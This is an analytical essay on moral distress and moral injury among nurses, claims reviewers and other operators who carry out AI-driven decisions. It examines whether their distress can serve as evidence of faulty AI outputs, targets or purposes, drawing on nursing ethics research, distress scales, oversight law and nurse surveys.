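# Moral distress among people who carry out AI decisions, and its use as an oversight signal

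## What are moral distress and moral injury, and who carries out AI decisions?

Moral distress is the distress people feel when they have to do something they judge wrong, or cannot do what they know is right. The philosopher Andrew Jameton named it in 1984, after listening to nurses. It also affects operators, the people who carry out, approve or communicate decisions that an automated system has made or strongly steered, such as nurses, insurance claims reviewers, benefits officers and drone crews. An operator's feeling that a decision is wrong may be evidence of misalignment, a gap between what the system causes to be done and what it should do. The fault may lie in the system's output, its target or its purpose. Few researchers have studied that possibility directly, and most knowledge of the distress itself comes from nursing and from work with soldiers.

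Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, experienced a small case of moral distress when she received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The man had leukaemia, and she was sure the algorithm had not taken that into account. According to her account in The Wall Street Journal, retold in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she risked discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the man's blood, at some risk of infection and some cost to him, and the test came back negative. She told the newspaper that she feels "moral distress when I know the right thing to do" and cannot do it.

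### Moral distress

Jameton got the idea of moral distress from nurses he taught. In *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, Jameton (2017) recalls that experienced clinicians among them regretted performing painful procedures on patients they thought beyond cure. A common example was suctioning people who had spent weeks on a respirator and were not going to leave the hospital alive. Bioethics textbooks of the time taught readers to reason through hard choices, but these nurses had already decided what was right and could not act on it. Jameton's 1984 definition therefore requires both that the person knows what ought to be done and that obstacles within the institution make it "nearly impossible" to do it. McCarthy and Monteverde (2018) defend this definition in *The Standard Account of Moral Distress and Why We Should Keep It*.

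Critics have questioned both halves of the definition, and Jameton repeats their questions. They ask whether it is ever really impossible to act or whether that depends on how the nurse sees it, and whether nurses know what is right or only firmly believe it. Both questions apply to Beebe's case. UC Davis told the Journal that it recommends its sepsis protocols but does not require them, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". On the hospital's account, she could have refused. The negative test later supported her professional judgement, but she had no proof at the bedside. McCarthy and Monteverde avoid both problems by defining moral distress in terms of what the person *believes* and *feels*: she believes that something wrong is happening and feels unable to act otherwise. In this sense, moral distress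 can be sincere even if the act was right or nobody would have punished a refusal.

By contrast, a nurse who cannot tell whether the alert is correct has moral uncertainty. If she sees two defensible actions that exclude each other, she has what Epstein and Delgado (2010), in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, call an ethical dilemma. Scholars have long disagreed about whether distress in these situations should count as moral distress. The philosopher Carina Fourie would count it. VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, go further and include any distress from an experience that threatens a person's sense of right and wrong or of the goodness of people and institutions. McCarthy and Monteverde object that such a broad definition draws attention away from the constraint, and therefore from the institution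 that imposes it.

The narrow definition is better for learning about an automated system from the people who work with it, because it covers only people who thought a decision was wrong and had to carry it out. Others can check that judgement. People who did not know what to do have made no judgement to check, though if there are many of them around one system, its decisions may be poorly explained.

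Burnout is the exhaustion and detachment that follow long strain at work. Unlike moral distress, it involves no moral judgement, so a nurse can burn out on a ward where she approves of every decision. *The Swedish translation and cultural adaptation of the Measure of Moral Distress* (Fischer-Grönlund and Brännström, 2021) lists burnout and leaving the profession among the risks of moral distress. But low staffing can cause both moral distress and exhaustion, so an exhausted workforce is weak evidence about any particular decision or piece of software.

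Moral distress may also last beyond the episode that caused it. In 1993 Jameton distinguished initial distress, the frustration and anger people feel when they run into an obstacle, from reactive distress, which they feel when they have not acted on that first reaction. George Webster and Françoise Baylis later used the term moral residue for what people carry with them after they have seriously compromised themselves in such a situation. In 2009 Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed that this residue builds up. In their model, distress rises during an episode and falls when it ends, but not all the way, so the next episode starts from a higher level. They called this the crescendo effect. If they are right, a nurse's reaction to tonight's alert depends partly on all the earlier ones, so the strength of that reaction is a poor guide to how bad tonight's alert is.

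It is easier to support the claim that moral distress lingers than the claim that it accumulates. Vinckers and Landeweer (2025), in *Moral distress among healthcare professionals in long-term care settings*, review a Finnish survey of social workers. Those with reactive distress were on sick leave more often, and were less willing to stay in their posts, than colleagues without moral distress. But the survey compares different people, and researchers would have to follow the same workers through repeated episodes to show that distress accumulates.

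### Moral injury

Moral injury is more serious than moral distress. It is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's deep moral beliefs, or from being betrayed into such acts. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for twenty years, drew the idea from his patients' stories and from the Iliad, in which Agamemnon publicly dishonours Achilles, his most effective commander. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) writes that it requires a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation.

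In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (2009), Litz, Stein and colleagues shifted the focus to the soldier's own conduct. Their working definition covers perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". In their model, how the person explains such an event determines whether it does lasting damage. A soldier who attributes it to the extraordinary demands of war can recover, but one who attributes it to a permanent flaw in his character feels ashamed and withdraws from people who might have changed his judgment of himself.

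Shay regards the two versions as complementary, and one of his examples resembles an operator's situation. A superior orders a Marine to leave a wounded friend behind, and the Marine obeys. Someone with authority has betrayed him, and he has also abandoned his friend. A benefits officer who cuts off a family's income because a system flagged them and a manager insisted could be in the same position. In contrast, the stakes in Beebe's blood draw were modest, and nothing in her account suggests lasting harm.

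Moral distress can still turn into moral injury. VanderWeele and colleagues place the two on one spectrum and separate them by persistence, and they allow that brief distress may eventually become persistent if it keeps recurring. Their proposal is about definitions and does not establish how many distressing events this would take.

Post-traumatic stress disorder overlaps with moral injury but stems from fear for one's life. Litz and colleagues reviewed studies of Vietnam veterans and found that exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance, but apparently not with the constant state of alarm that follows life-threatening danger. In one of those studies, veterans who had killed in light combat had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had seen heavy combat but had not killed. Shay disagrees about the state of alarm, reporting that betrayal by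 a leader left his patients' bodies as ready for attack as a physical assault would have.

Neither moral distress nor moral injury is a psychiatric diagnosis. Litz and colleagues did not ask for one, because they did not want to treat moral trouble as an illness. Shay accused the American Psychiatric Association of rejecting every diagnosis which implied that bad experience in adulthood can damage good character. In September 2025 the Association widened the category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard group that worked for the change, announced that the manual now recognises moral injury. This is a generous reading, because the entry is a Z code, a label for problems that deserve a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders. In *Moral, Religious, or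 Spiritual Problem*, Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) include dilemmas among moral problems, along with moral distress and moral injury. A tally of patients with the new code would therefore combine people who could not decide what was right with people who were unable to act on their judgment.

### How researchers measure them

The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals descends from a 38-item questionnaire for nurses, many of them in intensive care. Liao and Wang (2025) recount the questionnaire's history in *Psychometric development of a moral distress scale for healthcare education and practice*. The current version describes 27 situations. Respondents rate how often each one happens and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4, and the scorer multiplies the two ratings. One situation is taking part, out of fear of litigation, in care one disagrees with.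 A nurse who meets this fairly often (3) and finds it very distressing (4) scores 3 × 4 = 12 out of 16. The 27 products add up to a total between 0 and 432.

Multiplying frequency by distress loses information. A constant irritation (4 × 1) and a rare event that the respondent finds very distressing (1 × 4) both score 4, although anyone looking for a dangerous system would want to tell them apart. The items also depend on local conditions. Swedish staff who tried out the questionnaire found litigation a strange thing to fear, so Fischer-Grönlund and Brännström changed the wording to fear of being reported. No item mentions an automated system. Beebe could record her blood draw only under a general item, such as care she disagreed with, and her total score would not show that an alert had led to it.

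The Moral Distress Thermometer, which Lucia Wocial and Michael Weaver published in 2013, is much quicker. Respondents answer a single question, how much moral distress they have felt at work over the past two weeks, by marking a number from 0 to 10 on a drawing of a thermometer. A hospital could use it before and after installing new software. A jump from 3 to 7 would be worth looking into, though the score alone would not show what caused it.

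The Moral Injury Outcome Scale measures after-effects. *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (2022) describes how an international group developed it from interviews with service members, veterans, clinicians and chaplains. Respondents first identify whether the event that troubles them was something they did or failed to do, something they saw others do, or something another person did to them. They then rate their agreement with each of 14 statements from 0 to 4, for a maximum score of 56. *Association of potentially morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms*, a study of British veterans, gives "I blame myself" and "I lost trust in others" as examples of the statements.

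The statements fall into two groups, shame and violated trust, which roughly match the injuries that Litz and Shay described. *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses* has since tested the scale on hospital staff. The cutoff for a high score is less settled. In an Australian sample, a score of 37 or more was associated with impaired functioning, but *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, cautions that the figure may differ in other populations.

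### How free operators are to refuse

Constraint is part of the definition of moral distress, so an operator's freedom to override the system, meaning to reject or change its output, matters a great deal.

Some operators can override an AI's recommendation without permission or penalty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) mentions a tool that assesses university applications, where the person in charge can disregard the tool's recommendation. Such a person may feel guilty after following bad advice, but she will seldom have moral distress in the narrow sense unless something internal, such as self-doubt, kept her from overriding it.

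Other operators can override the AI, but at some risk to themselves. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart got the outcome he wanted, but he had to defy an order and was lucky that a physician overheard.

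Some operators only execute or communicate decisions. Under Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), inpatient nurses who see an alert must notify the provider, who directs the patient's care, and document that they did so. The alert uses fixed rules, not machine learning, but the nurse's position would be the same either way. At Duke University's hospital, nurses had to phone doctors with warnings from an AI system that gave no reasons. According to the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurses gathered extra information about the patient before calling, and some staff made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched medical records for keywords.

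A survey by National Nurses United, an American union, found nurses in all three positions. Among nurses whom AI had prompted towards choices they thought were bad for patients, 17 percent said they could override it, 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 percent said they could not override it. These are the nurses' own accounts, and an employer might classify the same people differently. For example, UC Davis says Beebe was free to use her judgement, but she describes a rule she had to obey. To find out which position its operators are in, an organisation would have to look at what happens to those who refuse, as well as at the written policy.

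Rules on human oversight assume that the operator can freely override the system. Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Article 14 calls for an overseer who can disregard, override or reverse an output. The rules assume this because oversight exists to reduce risk, and a person who cannot change what happens cannot reduce it. Sterz and colleagues therefore say an overseer needs four things: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. They exclude people who only observe and people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody considers.

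The people who experience moral distress thus tend not to be the ones who can provide effective oversight. The nurse who can only relay an alert may know more about the patient than anyone else in the building, but she lacks the power to serve as the law's safeguard. She is also the person most likely to meet Jameton's definition of moral distress. National Nurses United demands that clinicians have the right to override AI decisions, which would give bedside staff the power that oversight rules presuppose.

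## What could a worker's distress reveal about an AI system?

A nurse who can only relay an alert has no power to correct the system, but her distress might alert someone who has. The argument for using distress in this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators see cases that the system's designers do not.
2. Operators feel distress when a decision clashes with what they see or with what they value.
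3. Therefore, their distress is evidence that the system is misaligned.

A worker's distress is evidence of misalignment, though not proof, if it is more likely when the system is misaligned than when it is not. Most of the support for this argument comes from the work of ethicists and nurses, who have made similar arguments about hospitals, not AI.

### Do operators see what designers miss?

The nurses in the sepsis cases apparently did, since Hart noticed the dialysis catheter and Beebe knew about the leukaemia. Staff also see how software fits with everything else at work. *Moral Distress and Institutional Responsibility* (Rorty and Mishra, 2014) describes a survey of hospitalists, the physicians who care for patients during a hospital stay. One source of their distress was a 40-year-old medical record system that did not connect with four other computers, a problem no physician could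 have fixed alone.

But designers can see things that operators cannot. Someone with the results of 100,000 applications can notice that a system rejects people from one district slightly more often than similar people elsewhere, while a caseworker who handles twenty files a week sees too few cases to notice this.

Operators also see a skewed selection of cases. A benefits officer meets families whom the system wrongly accused of fraud, but she does not meet the people who cheated undetected. A nurse sees the healthy patient who had a needless blood test, but she cannot tell which of her other patients would have died without an alert. Operators' distress is therefore more likely to expose harm the system causes than harm it fails to prevent.

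The premise is strongest for operators who deal directly with the person affected and have information that the system lacks. It is weak for a claims reviewer who receives only a score and a recommended decision, because she has little to compare them with.

### Does the distress come from the decision?

People become distressed at work for many reasons. In *Overestimating prevalence?*, Oelhafen, Monteverde and Trachsel (2024) consider a professional who reports moral distress about an overwhelming workload. She may believe her patients are getting unsafe care, or the work may simply be wearing her out.

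Most questionnaires cannot separate these possibilities. *Measuring moral distress and moral injury*, a review of 42 scales, found that most of them measure troubling events and people's reactions together, and that scales labelled "moral distress" typically assess general distress. Oelhafen and colleagues want researchers to measure events and reactions separately, so that they can test whether the events cause the distress or something else, such as short staffing, causes it directly. A hospital that installed a sepsis tool and cut nursing posts in the same month would need separate measures to find out which change had upset its nurses.

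Even distress about a particular decision may come from how the decision reached the operator. In an earlier study that Oelhafen and colleagues cite, some midwives found late-term abortions distressing, and more so when they had to give the medication without taking part in the decision or understanding the couple's reasons. Austin (2017), in *What Is the Role of Ethics Consultation in the Moral Habitability*, writes that staff may feel less moral distress if they understand why their organisation made a decision and can discuss it with the people responsible. A nurse who has to pass on an unexplained AI warning may therefore feel distressed even when the warning is correct. Her distress would be evidence of a poor explanation, which the hospital should also want to know about.

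To be useful, a distress report, meaning a record that an operator felt wrong about carrying out a particular decision, has to include her reason. Readers can then tell whether the decision clashes with what she sees or with what she values. A colleague could confirm Hart's objection by looking at the catheter, but checking a chart won't settle the objection of a midwife who believes that late abortion is wrong.

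The absence of distress is weak evidence that all is well. Austin describes "moral sore spots", bad practices so common in an organisation that staff have stopped questioning them. One of her examples is putting off conversations with patients and families about the care they would want. Operators could get used to a harmful AI system in the same way.

### Can an emotion be evidence?

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the decision conflicts with the operator's own view. The conclusion, which is about what the system *should* do, also requires the premise that operators' views are a reasonably good guide to what should happen. Training and experience make that premise plausible for clinical facts, but it is harder to defend when an operator feels uneasy and cannot say why.

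Jaggar (1989), in *Love and knowledge*, argues that people often need emotion to know things, whereas Western philosophers have mostly treated it as a threat to knowledge. In her account, emotions are about something and involve a judgement, so someone who is angry sees herself as wronged. She calls emotions "outlaw emotions" when they conflict with a society's dominant perceptions and values, such as the resentment of someone who is supposed to be grateful for welfare payments. These feelings may be the "first indications that something is wrong" with the accepted account of a situation, and the person may realise only on reflection that she had noticed cruelty or injustice.

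A benefits officer might have an outlaw emotion if she believed her managers' assurance that a fraud model was objective but still felt uneasy about sending out its letters. An operator with moral distress in the narrow sense, by contrast, already believes that the decision is wrong. Her judgement and reasons are the main evidence, and her distress adds only that the matter seemed serious enough to trouble her.

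Philosophers disagree about how an emotion could support a belief. Silva (2021), in *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions*, compares two answers. On the motivational view, which Michael Brady defends, an emotion prompts people to look for reasons, and only the reasons they find can justify the belief. On the justificatory view, emotions work like perceptions. If a ball looks red, I have some reason to believe it is red, unless I learn the lighting is odd. Likewise, if an act feels wrong, I have some reason to believe it is wrong, even before I can explain why.

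Silva tests both views on an imaginary woman, Raquel, whose society has no concept of sexual harassment. A stranger squeezes her body on a night out. Some of her friends are excited for her and others are jealous. She believes that she should feel flattered, but she feels angry and concludes that what he did was not OK. Silva thinks her conclusion is justified but that neither view easily explains why. If she has to find reasons first, the beliefs she grew up with will make that difficult. If her anger is enough by itself, her belief that she should be flattered still counts against it. Operators could have similar trouble, because someone trained to believe that the model outperforms human judgement has a reason to dismiss her own unease.

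An organisation can mostly avoid choosing between the motivational and justificatory views, because on both views unease is a reason to investigate the case, and an investigator may have access to records that the operator lacks. The choice matters if the investigator finds nothing. On the motivational view, the unease has prompted an investigation and gives no further support to the operator's belief. On the justificatory view, it still supports the belief a little, and I would give it more weight if several operators had felt it independently.

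Prejudice, disgust and habit can also feel like moral insight. Jaggar acknowledges that people in an unequal society absorb racism, homophobia and contempt for women as gut responses, which can persist after they have changed their minds. A housing officer who feels revulsion when a system approves a flat for a former prisoner may mistake that feeling for conscience. Habit can also remove distress. Oelhafen and colleagues report that experienced midwives did not generally regard abortion as a moral issue. They may have understood it better than their colleagues did, or just grown used to it.

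Jaggar replies that emotions are indispensable to knowledge but always open to challenge. She considers an emotion appropriate if it belongs to a society in which everyone thrives, or helps to bring one about, though she admits that this test is extremely vague. She also argues that subordinated people's emotions are more likely to be appropriate, because their position gives them a less distorted view. This argument is harder to apply to operators. The housing officer is subordinate to her manager but has power over the applicant, and her low rank does not protect against prejudice towards him, so someone still has to examine her reasons.

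### What moral distress scales record

In *Moral Distress: What Are We Measuring?*, Laura Kolbe and Inmaculada de Melo-Martin argue that if moral distress results from illegitimate constraints on clinicians, researchers need instruments that provide information about those constraints, and that the main instruments do not. A score does not show whether the respondent was right about the clinical facts, whether her distress was really moral, or whether anyone should try to eliminate it.

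The *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)* defines moral distress in terms of what professionals "believe to be ethically appropriate", so a nurse who correctly thinks that a dose is dangerous and a nurse who has misread the chart could give identical answers. Respondents also rate how distressed they would be by situations they have never experienced. These ratings do not affect the total, because the scorer multiplies them by a frequency of zero, but anyone who analysed the distress ratings alone would be mixing distress that people had felt with distress they had only imagined.

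Newham (2020), in *Morality, normativity and measuring moral distress*, suggests that a single definition of moral distress would also have to require that the distress be warranted. He doubts that anyone can currently measure this, because philosophers disagree about what makes an event a moral one. He would instead measure general psychological distress, then ask people with high scores about its causes.

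*Measuring Moral Distress* (2023), a critical reply to Kolbe and de Melo-Martin, agrees that the existing tools have shortcomings and proposes educating clinicians. Education might help respondents tell moral distress from exhaustion, but it would not establish whether a particular dose was dangerous. Another reply, *Moral Distress* (2023), welcomes Kolbe and de Melo-Martin's reflection on methods but objects to the impression it gives of the measures.

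Scores on moral distress scales are not just noise. In *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*, an analysis of 653 surveys, moral distress was higher where staff rated their hospital's ethical climate lower. The correlation was −0.55, so differences in one score account for about 30 percent of the variation in the other. But ethical climate, as Rorty and Mishra explain it, is the extent to which people *feel* that their organisation lives up to its values. The study therefore connects staff opinions with other staff opinions, and it does not establish that the hospitals with high scores were treating patients wrongly.

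I think the criticism is valid against treating a high score as proof of wrongdoing. It applies less to distress reports about particular decisions, because someone can open the file and check the operator's reason.

### The ethical canary

Some writers on health care ethics compare moral distress to an "ethical canary", after the birds miners took underground to warn of poisonous gas. They see rising distress as a sign that a workplace is becoming unsafe. Lisa Wolf, who directs a research institute at the Emergency Nurses Association, told Relias Media that emergency nurses' moral distress is "the canary in the coal mine". Nurses in her focus groups had described a profound feeling of being unable to care for patients as they wanted.

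A 2016 article in The Journal of Clinical Ethics treats reports of moral distress and burnout as "crucial data". It describes a virtuous cycle in which distress points to something the organisation could improve, and the improvement then reduces the distress. This requires staff who can speak without fear of retribution and leaders who can listen without becoming defensive.

The usual alternative is to treat distress as the worker's own problem and teach her to cope. Rorty and Mishra call the crudest version the "suck it up, you wimp!" approach. Epstein and Hurst argue in *Looking at the Positive Side of Moral Distress* (2017) that the causes lie in the system itself. They also warn that moral distress is not inherently good, so an organisation that finds it informative should still remove its causes.

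A single report may reflect the person more than the organisation, but patterns are more informative. Rorty and Mishra note that repeated appeals to a hospital's ethics committee from the same unit signal that staff there need better ways of working together. The same reasoning could help locate a fault in an AI system. If twenty clinics use the same software and nurses object to it in only one, the problem may lie in that clinic, but the software is a more likely cause if nurses object in all twenty.

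Outside health care, there is less support for treating moral distress as a warning sign. Ethical Systems' *Now Is the Perfect Time to Ask Your Employees About Their Moral Distress* recommends that companies in every industry use moral distress to find their ethical failings. Its main example from business is Wells Fargo, the American bank whose employees opened sham accounts for customers. The article assumes that these employees felt unable to do the right thing, but acknowledges that little research has explored whether they felt that way.

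Distress can also fall while the fault remains. If explanations make staff feel better, a persuasive manager could calm them without changing a bad decision. The most troubled people may also leave. In the analysis of 653 surveys, respondents who were considering leaving their jobs had an average moral distress score of 168, compared with 94 for the others. If many of them resigned, the hospital's average score would fall even if nothing else improved.

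### Three kinds of fault

A worker's distress may point to a fault in an AI system's output, target or purpose. These faults differ in how easily anyone other than the worker could find them.

A system produces a *faulty output* when it fails at its own task. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to find claimants with undeclared wages, and the software confuses two women who have the same name. An officer has seen the flagged woman's payslips but has to suspend her payments anyway. The officer's distress is well founded, but the agency does not need it to find such errors, because developers could check a sample of the flags against employers' records.

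A system has a *faulty target* when it does its set task well, but the task is a poor substitute for what the organisation says it wants. Suppose a council wants home care to go to the people who need it most, and its system allocates hours by predicting how many each person will use. The system predicts low use for a widow who has never had a carer, so she gets few hours. She can then use only those few hours, which makes the prediction accurate. A care worker who finds her unable to wash herself can see that she needs more care than she uses, but a test of the system's predictions would not reveal this. The council would have to measure need separately, and it might not think to do so until someone complained.

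A system has a *faulty purpose* when it does what the organisation wants, but that goal is unlawful or wrong. Suppose an insurer uses a model to identify patients who are unlikely to appeal, so that it can refuse their valid claims. The model could be accurate, secure and equally reliable for men and women, and pass every other technical test. Greater accuracy would make it more harmful. The reviewer who signs the refusals may be one of the few people who both know about the practice and object to it.

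Distress is therefore most valuable for finding faulty targets and purposes, where technical tests may give no warning. These faults are also harder to confirm. Payslips can settle whether the software confused two women, but to confirm a faulty target, someone has to compare the results with the organisation's stated aims. Austin describes such a mismatch in hospitals that promise compassion in their mission statements but put efficiency first. Confirming a faulty purpose takes a legal or moral judgement, on which reasonable people may differ. An official who must carry out a lawful benefit cut that she considers cruel may feel just as bad as one who must carry out an unlawful cut.

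### Who should receive the report?

The software team can deal with the confused names, and the council's managers can choose a better target. But the claims reviewer would achieve little by reporting to the insurer's executives. They already know what the model does and want it to do that, so they would learn only that she objects.

Her report needs to reach someone with authority over the insurer, such as a regulator or a court. If the practice is lawful but wrong, only legislators may be able to stop it. Rorty and Mishra similarly argue that some causes of moral distress are as unavoidable for a hospital as for an individual clinician, and that only changes in law, regulation, payment policy or society can remove them.

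Operators often cannot tell which kind of fault they have found. The officer who sees a wrongful suspension may have found a bug or a deliberate policy of suspending people first and checking later. If she has to choose who receives her report, she may send evidence of wrongdoing to the people responsible for it. It would be safer to copy every report to someone independent of the managers who run the system. That person could also notice if the supposed bugs always saved the agency money. An organisation with a faulty purpose has little reason to set this up voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

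## How often does carrying out AI decisions distress people?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often operators feel moral distress about AI decisions. The closest to a direct measurement is a survey of 239 nurses at one Romanian hospital, which reports average scores rather than the share of nurses who were distressed. Other nurses have told unions, researchers and journalists about AI decisions they thought were wrong, but nobody has counted how many nurses feel that way. Studies of military drone crews contain more figures, but those crews were mostly carrying out decisions made by people.

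### The Timișoara survey

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. Of the 271 nurses they approached, 88 percent completed the questionnaire. The hospital was gradually adding three kinds of AI tool to its electronic records. One gave patients colour-coded risk scores and prompted staff to escalate when a score was high enough. Another reordered nurses' task lists by its estimate of how ill each patient was, and the third suggested text for their notes.

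The researchers measured moral distress with ten questions, which they adapted from an older scale to cover digital systems as well as other constraints. One was whether nurses felt "pressured to follow a system-generated recommendation" that conflicted with their clinical judgement. The standard questionnaires lack questions of this kind. Another twelve questions measured alert fatigue, the loss of sensitivity to warnings that comes from having too many.

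The main outcome was how strongly nurses intended to override the AI. They read eight short scenarios, such as one in which a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to dismiss or change the recommendation. Half of them scored 13 or less on a scale from 8 to 40, so the typical nurse expected to usually go along with the AI. The average moral distress score was 22.6 on a scale from 10 to 50. This scale has no cutoff for counting a nurse as morally distressed, and the total combines distress about software with distress about everything else.

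Nurses with more moral distress had stronger intentions to override alerts, after the researchers adjusted for alert fatigue, mental workload, sleep problems and several other factors (standardised coefficient β = 0.24). If two nurses are alike on all those factors but one scores a standard deviation (7.4 points) higher on moral distress, the model predicts that this nurse will score 0.24 standard deviations, or about 1.6 points, higher on intention to override. Alert fatigue had a somewhat larger coefficient (β = 0.32, or about 2.2 points). The whole model explained 34 percent of the variation between nurses in intention to override. A hospital that counted overrides to find moral objections would also count many that came from alert fatigue.

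Clej and colleagues suspected that too many alerts might cause moral distress, which would make nurses want to override the AI. In their analysis, moral distress accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and intention to override. This indirect link was weaker where nurses reported more psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can question decisions or admit errors without punishment. It was 0.142 for nurses who reported low psychological safety and 0.041 for those who reported high. However, the nurses answered every question in one sitting, so the survey cannot show which came first. A nurse who already distrusts the AI may find its alerts more tiresome and feel more pressured by them.

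Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The average intention to override was 9.4 among the third of nurses with the least alert fatigue and 18.9 among the third with the most. A difference that large would normally go with a correlation of around 0.6, but the reported correlation is 0.38. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the exact coefficients.

The researchers also classified 98 of the nurses (41.0 percent) as balanced in their trust, 77 (32.2 percent) as resistant to AI, and 64 (26.8 percent) as over-trusting. The over-trusting nurses reported the least strain, including the least moral distress. The resistant nurses reported the most strain and the least psychological safety. If people who trust an AI system too much feel little distress about it, low distress in a workforce could be a sign of over-trust.

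But the groups are weak evidence for that. A statistical procedure formed them from six scores (alert fatigue, moral distress, mental workload, sleep problems, resilience and psychological safety), so they differ in strain largely because they were sorted by it. The researchers looked at each group's attitude to AI and named the groups only afterwards. They never checked whether the AI's recommendations were correct, so nobody knows whether the 64 nurses trusted it too much. Those nurses even scored highest on a questionnaire used elsewhere in the paper as a measure of balanced trust. The safer conclusion is that nurses under less strain were less inclined to override the AI's recommendations.

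Many of the nurses may have had little experience with the tools. Only 47 (19.7 percent) had received formal training or orientation on any tool, and the rest came across the tools during routine work, more often on some wards than others. The researchers had no logs of how many alerts each nurse saw or dismissed. Some answers may therefore reflect opinions about AI in general, and what a nurse says she would do in a scenario may differ from what she does on shift with a protocol to follow.

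### What other nurses report

Some clinicians expect moral distress before a tool exists. *Anticipatory moral distress in machine learning-based clinical decision support tool development* (2025) describes three focus groups in which clinicians helped to design a tool for spotting health risks in outpatient obstetric care. Participants expected it to be either promising or morally distressing. They thought it might contradict their judgement, reflect only part of what matters for a patient, or meet barriers to delivering care. For example, a tool might correctly identify a woman who needs help that her clinic cannot offer. Her nurse's distress would then come from the clinic's lack of resources rather than from an error in the output. Three groups at one institution cannot show how often these problems occur, but developers could use the list to decide what to ask staff once a tool is running.

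Nurses who already work with algorithms often disagree with them. In early 2024, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses, and half said their employer uses algorithms to estimate how ill patients are and how many hours of nursing they will need. Of that half, 69 percent said their own assessments did not match the computer's, or about 35 percent of all respondents. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the surveyed nurses had disagreed with a computer's prediction, but that share applies only to nurses who said their employers use these algorithms. About 12 percent of nurses said AI helps generate their handoffs, the reports nurses give each other when a patient changes hands. Of those nurses, 48 percent found mismatches, or roughly 6 percent of all respondents.

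In facilities that use scores to predict a patient's outcome or readiness for discharge, 40 percent of nurses said they could not change the scores. Where devices capture images and sound to rate things such as pain and wounds, 29 percent said they could not change the ratings. The survey found many nurses who disagreed with a system and many who could not change its output, but the published results do not show how many were in both groups or whether anyone was distressed. The respondents were union members who chose to reply to a union that wanted an immediate pause on AI in health care. Nurses with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages are not a reliable estimate for nurses in general.

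Nurses described some of these disagreements to Scientific American. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who had to draw blood from the man with leukaemia, also worked with BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that sent vague alerts about vital signs. She often checked on patients after an alert and found nothing wrong, and she felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. UC Davis dropped the device after piloting it for about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage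 over the existing monitors.

Mitchell and Beebe mostly describe distrust and wasted effort. A nurse on one of Kaiser's telephone advice lines told The Markup about an experience closer to moral distress. An elderly woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis called, and the nurse realised the woman badly needed someone to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but stopped herself, because she feared a long call would lower her monthly performance score and get her reprimanded.

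It is less clear that AI was to blame. The nurse was one of seven current and former call-centre nurses The Markup interviewed, and their main complaint was pressure to finish calls within 15 minutes. Kaiser denies that it uses average call length to assess staff. It tested an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice, but the tests ended in November 2024, before the call with the dying woman. Another of the seven, Pa Vue, described a situation more like an operator's. As a union representative in performance meetings, she has seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software's recommendations.

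*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) draws on focus groups with nurses and was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse whose day is a composite of real nurses' experiences. Susan did not want the shift, but in a week she found nobody who could override the AI scheduling system. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Each of these things may have happened to someone, but a composite character cannot show how often they happen or whether they happen to the same person. Wells and Park also found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

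Better numbers would not be hard to get. *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, covers six hospitals in Egypt, where researchers interviewed 14 nurses about AI decision support and surveyed 210 in intensive care. The survey measured how nurses make decisions and how much care goes undone, but not moral distress, which would have taken only a few more questions to measure.

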